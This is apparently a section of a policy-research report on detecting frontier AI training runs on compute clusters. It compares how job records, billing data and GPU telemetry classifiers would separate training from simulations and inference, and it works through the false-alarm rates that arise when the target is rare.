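#### Simulations

*Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) describes Frontier-E, a simulation of how gas and dark matter formed the structure of the universe. It tracked four trillion particles and ran for just over a week on 9,000 nodes of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The program saved checkpoints continuously because machines of this size are often interrupted.

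Frontier-E looks much like part of a training run in size and duration. Each Frontier node has four accelerators, each capable of about 383 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the accelerators Frontier-E used could perform at most about $8.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations in a week. If job 730412 ran on H100s, the ceiling for its seven-day second attempt would be $9.8 \times 10^{24}$. The simulation performed far fewer operations than its ceiling. Its highest measured rate was 513 thousand trillion per second, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a week, which is less than 4 percent of the ceiling.

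Network and storage readings could separate training from simulation more easily. Frontier-E took 625 global time steps, about one every 16 minutes, while the training that Salpekar and colleagues measured took a step about every 20 seconds. The simulation spent about 80 percent of its running time calculating short-range forces, which each node could do without exchanging data with the others. It also wrote more than 90 petabytes of checkpoints. If it saved one per global step, each would have been about 144 terabytes, roughly 200 times as large as a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters. Other simulations may exchange data more often or save much less, so these differences would not identify all of them.

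Climate models tend to run as chains of jobs. *Changing Run Length*, a tutorial from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), describes a model that simulates about ten years per day of computing on a machine that limits jobs to 12 hours, so a 100-year simulation needs 20 jobs. *Chapter 5. Running a case*, from UCAR, the consortium that manages NCAR, describes a setting that automatically resubmits the model until a counter reaches zero. The user sets how much time the model simulates in each job, so these jobs will probably end as COMPLETED, whereas many training jobs run until TIMEOUT. But a training program can also stop itself before the time limit.

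The owner of the cluster may be a better clue than any of these patterns. Simulations on thousands of nodes are normal at a national laboratory and probably rare at a company that rents accelerators to AI developers. The starting odds in the formula therefore depend on the site, even when the pattern is the same.

#### Inference services

An inference service is fairly easy to recognise if the scheduler records each copy of the model separately. If the customer runs the whole service inside one Slurm job, the record contains only a large allocation with no restarts.

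Changes in a job's size might help distinguish a service from training, because many services receive more requests during the day than at night. An operator that pays by the hour could remove copies of the service in the evening and add them in the morning. Elastic training can also follow a daily pattern if it expands into the machines that a service releases at night, but it would then grow while the service shrinks.

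Traffic with external networks may be a better sign. A service has to receive requests and send answers, while Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to exchange little data with the outside. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster and sometimes charge for it, so they could check this traffic even when the customer runs its own scheduler.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam ran on about 10,500 GPUs. Most of the machines were doing inference, although the job's purpose was training. An investigator who classified each machine separately and went with the majority would mistake the job for an inference service.

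Most failures did not force a full restart, so an investigator would do better to look for a group of nodes that stop together within the allocation than to count restarts of the whole allocation.

A regulator would have to decide whether this work belongs in $T$ before looking at any records. Under SB 53 its computation counts towards the legal total, so a search designed only to find pretraining could miss part of the computation that the law covers.

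#### Many medium experiments

A company might use a reserved cluster of 2,048 nodes to run 64 experiments on 32 nodes each. Job records are most useful in this case, because Slurm would list 64 jobs, each with its own start and end time.

Many experiments also don't need to start together. ADMIN Magazine's *Mixed Workload Scheduling* gives the example of a hyperparameter sweep, in which a user trains a model many times with different settings. The jobs can start whenever machines become free, whereas a simulation of fluid flow may need all 256 of its processes at once. A single large training run can also need all its processes at once.

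Measurements of the chips would be less helpful, because all 64 experiments are training runs. The measurements could show that the cluster was training models without showing whether it was training one model or 64.

### Coarse records as a filter

Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably detect large-scale pretraining and inference. They argue that very few customers have access to enough hardware for a frontier run, so a provider can ignore the vast majority of the work on its machines. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network is much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. With billing data alone, the provider can identify such customers and check whether their rentals were long enough for a run above a given size.

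The filter's minimum size needs to be chosen carefully. Reaching $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34 percent of peak speed, according to the same paper. If peak speed is taken to be the chip's 16-bit peak, about 38,000 would be enough at the same 34 percent. A provider that looked only at customers with 60,000 or more chips could therefore miss a run that passed $10^{26}$ operations.

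Under the proposed process, the provider verifies the identity of each customer who passes the size filter and asks what the machines are for. It then compares the answer with the result of an automatic classifier, which could be a set of simple thresholds or a machine learning model. The provider would have developed this classifier on examples of known work from the same type of cluster. If the result is uncertain, staff investigate further.

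Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to differ from other work in the number of accelerators, a fairly constant rate of arithmetic, regular communication between and within nodes, and little outside traffic. Of these, a scheduler's job records normally contain only the number of accelerators. Their judgement that classification is feasible therefore applies to a provider with several kinds of measurement and gives less support to a method that uses job records alone.

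### A rule with three thresholds

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a simple rule that a provider could apply to each workload. If the customer declares that the work is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, it compares three quantities with fixed thresholds: the total number of operations $C_W$, the rate of operations over the duration $t_W$, and the bandwidth between nodes $B_W$, which is how much data they can exchange per second. The tests are

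$$C_W \ge C, \qquad \frac{C_W}{t_W} \ge R, \qquad B_W \ge B .$$

The rule labels the workload "training" if it passes all three tests, "potentially training" if it passes one or two, and "non-training" if it passes none. The total and the rate can be theoretical figures calculated from the hardware and the time.

For $C$, Seferis and Fist suggest $10^{24}$ operations. This is one hundredth of the $10^{26}$ threshold in the former US executive order, and the margin allows for a run that consists of many jobs. They would set $R$ so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three to four years. If a frontier model needs $10^{26}$ operations and training it at $R$ takes three years, $R$ is about $1.06 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, or the combined peak speed of about 1,070 H100s.

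Job records can support the tests of total and rate if the investigator knows the type of chip. The next table applies those two tests to the examples above, with ceilings based on 16-bit operations. It assumes H100s except for Frontier-E, and one week except for the reinforcement learning:

| Work | Total operations, at most | Operations per second, at most | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
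| Second attempt at job 730412 | $9.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ | Both |
| Frontier-E simulation | $8.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | Both |
| Inference service on 2,048 nodes | $9.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ | Both |
| One copy in that service, on four nodes | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{16}$ | Neither |
| Reinforcement learning on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{19}$ | Both |
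| One of 64 experiments, on 32 nodes | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ | Neither |

The two tests separate large work from small work, but not training from other work. The simulation passes both, while the small experiment fails both even though it is training. "Non-training" in this rule therefore means "too small to be frontier training". The result for the inference service depends on whether the scheduler records it as one allocation or as 512 copies.

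Neither Slurm's standard job record nor a Kubernetes Job contains the bandwidth between nodes. Without it, an investigator could never label an undeclared job "training", because a job must pass all three tests to get that label. A provider could look up the speed of its own network, but nodes in an AI cluster usually have fast connections, so nearly every job there could pass the bandwidth test. A job needs to pass only one test to count as "potentially training", so even a ten-minute experiment would qualify. Measured traffic would be more informative than connection speed.

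Seferis and Fist argue for the rule but do not test it on real workloads. They want it to err on the side of caution and think unnecessary inspections would be affordable because so few companies can pay for frontier training.

### Classifiers that use hardware readings

Most of the experimental evidence comes from measurements of the machines. An early example is the 2022 MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains readings from more than 3,000 workloads on AI accelerators. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on these data distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, though this is a different task from separating training from inference or simulation. They also mention studies of other high-performance computing that reached similar accuracy, some using only power readings.

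They doubted that such results would carry over to frontier clusters. Researchers had mostly produced the labelled examples by running the programs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The experiments also covered only a few hardware configurations and scales. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

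Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether data from NVIDIA's standard monitoring library can show that a GPU is training a model. They collected nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. They made 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, on nine GPU models and on machines with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier was a random forest that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, and they never tested it on data from a run they had used to train it.

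The classifier was right for 98.2 percent of 30-second periods. It recognised 98.9 percent of the periods that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. It also worked well on GPU models absent from its training data, as long as that data covered a variety of other GPU models. Accuracy falls if customers split or disguise their work, though nearly half of the training runs in this experiment were already disguised.

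These results are encouraging, but the experiment was tiny compared with frontier training. The runs used about 117 GPU-hours in total, which a job on 16,384 GPUs uses in 26 seconds. Only 65 runs were scientific computing, and the listed training runs include no reinforcement learning. Scale might make detection easier, because GPUs that train together have to exchange data in recognisable ways. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of the training on several GPUs, but one machine with eight GPUs is much smaller than a cluster with thousands of nodes.

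They also argue that a physical constraint helps the investigator. To learn from text, a model has to process it forwards, as in inference, and then work backwards to calculate the gradients. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. A training GPU doesn't necessarily draw three times as much power, because a GPU doing inference can process more text in the same time. Someone monitoring a GPU who doesn't know how much text it has processed can't observe the ratio directly and has to rely on patterns over time.

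The error rates apply to 30-second periods, but an investigator needs to classify whole jobs. A seven-day job contains 20,160 such periods for each GPU. If the errors were random, a majority vote across a job's periods would remove nearly all of them. But accuracy was 98.15 percent with 5-second periods and 98.21 percent with 30-second periods, so six times as much data hardly helped. The errors probably cluster in particular programs that look like training for much of the time, and a longer record would not correct those errors.

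### Classifiers that use job metadata

There is far less evidence that jobs can be classified from their metadata alone (fields such as the user, job name and requested resources). Nobody appears to have published a test of whether these fields can identify large training runs. The closest studies predict other properties of jobs.

In *MCBound*, Antici, Bartolini and colleagues (2024) used data on 2.2 million jobs from Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, to predict before a job started whether memory or arithmetic would limit its speed. Their system combines the user name, job name, requested cores and nodes, software environment and requested processor frequency into a line of text, which a language model converts into 384 numbers. A classifier then compares the job with recent ones whose behaviour the researchers had already measured.

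The system, retrained every day, achieved an F1 score of about 0.9 in a test on more than 700,000 jobs. The F1 score combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of true cases the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. The result shows that metadata can be informative even though users write much of it themselves.

The method probably works because users submit similar jobs repeatedly. Antici and colleagues observe that people on Fugaku often submit batches of identical jobs, and one version of their classifier became less accurate when they included data more than 30 days old. But a frontier run has few close precedents. A classifier might learn that a certain team usually trains models, but it would have little basis for judging a new customer's first job on 2,048 nodes.

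In *Log-Based Identification, Classification, and Behavior Prediction of HPC Applications*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied jobs on Mira, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. They used 12 hardware counters to identify which program a job had run, with 99.1 percent accuracy. They also tried to predict how long jobs would run from the information available at submission, which they describe as very limited. Even after they added 30 minutes to each prediction, 14 percent of the jobs ran longer than predicted. Adding information about the software libraries each job used reduced this to 12 percent. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't prove that metadata would be equally poor at identifying training.

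Because job names are unreliable, Jakobsche and Ciorba, in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, compared the program files themselves, using a method that recognises similar files as well as identical ones. The method reached an F1 score of 0.90 on 5,333 files from 92 scientific applications. It would be less useful for AI, because many training jobs run the ordinary Python interpreter, as do many other programs. It also requires access to the customer's files.

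Operators have their own reasons for wanting more informative records. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) says that machine learning schedulers largely lack information about the purpose of their jobs, which makes it harder to estimate durations and handle failures. It proposes SchedMate, a system that uses language models to read source code, running logs and job history. Records with this added information could probably identify training much better than job names can, but cloud providers normally can't inspect their customers' code.

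### False alarms among 1,000 allocations

Even a classifier with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose that regulators examine 1,000 large allocations, 10 of which are frontier training runs, and that the error rates of Rahman and Tajdari apply to whole allocations. The expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
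| Other work | 30.3 | 959.7 | 990 |
| Total | 40.2 | 959.8 | 1,000 |

The classifier would find nearly all the target runs, but only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The formula gives the same answer, since a likelihood ratio of $0.989/0.0306$, or about 32, turns odds of 1 to 99 into roughly 1 to 3.

In the experiment, 97.4 percent of alarms were correct, because training made up more than half of the data. If 100 of the 1,000 allocations were frontier runs, 78 percent of alarms would be correct, and if only one were, 3 percent would be.

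The example optimistically assumes that none of the other 990 allocations is training a model. The classifier detects training of any size, so if 300 of the 990 were doing smaller-scale training, it would raise about 328 alarms, of which only 10 would be for frontier runs. Job records could help remove many of the other alarms, since they show whether an allocation held one large job or many medium ones. Hardware readings could help rule out simulations and inference services, which job records often can't. Using both should therefore work much better than using either alone, though nobody seems to have measured how much better.

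### A first filter or proof

As a first filter, the classifier in the example would reduce 1,000 allocations to about 40. If an inspector then asks each customer for an explanation, 30 false alarms may be acceptable because the filter misses almost no frontier runs. But if a flagged customer is fined or loses access to computing, three out of four penalties would fall on the wrong customers. This helps explain why Seferis and Fist welcome extra alarms while Heim and colleagues worry about a 5 percent error rate, even though Fist co-wrote both papers. Seferis and Fist assume that an inspection follows an alarm, whereas Heim and colleagues were considering what happens after a report to a regulator.

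The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built estimates the probability of training, and the user sets how high the estimate must be to raise an alarm. They suggest that a regulator searching for secret training would choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would choose a higher one to avoid troubling legitimate customers.

A second check based on different evidence can make an alarm much more reliable. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 91 percent of the allocations flagged by both would be frontier training. A developer's training logs or an interview with its engineers might provide that evidence. Another classifier using the same power readings probably would not, because the same unusual simulation could cause a false alarm in both.

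Records come closer to proof when they are used to rule something out. If complete records show that a customer held 256 H100s for a week, the computation cannot have exceeded $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ 16-bit operations, whatever the customer was doing. The limit for 8-bit operations is higher but still far below $10^{26}$. This conclusion requires no classifier and has no false-alarm rate, but it covers only the machines in those records.

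Records can also contradict a specific declaration, as when a customer reports 64 separate experiments but the scheduler lists one job on 2,048 nodes. The customer may have a good explanation, such as a program that runs all 64 experiments inside one job. The regulator would have a precise question to ask and could check the answer against the logs of the individual experiments.
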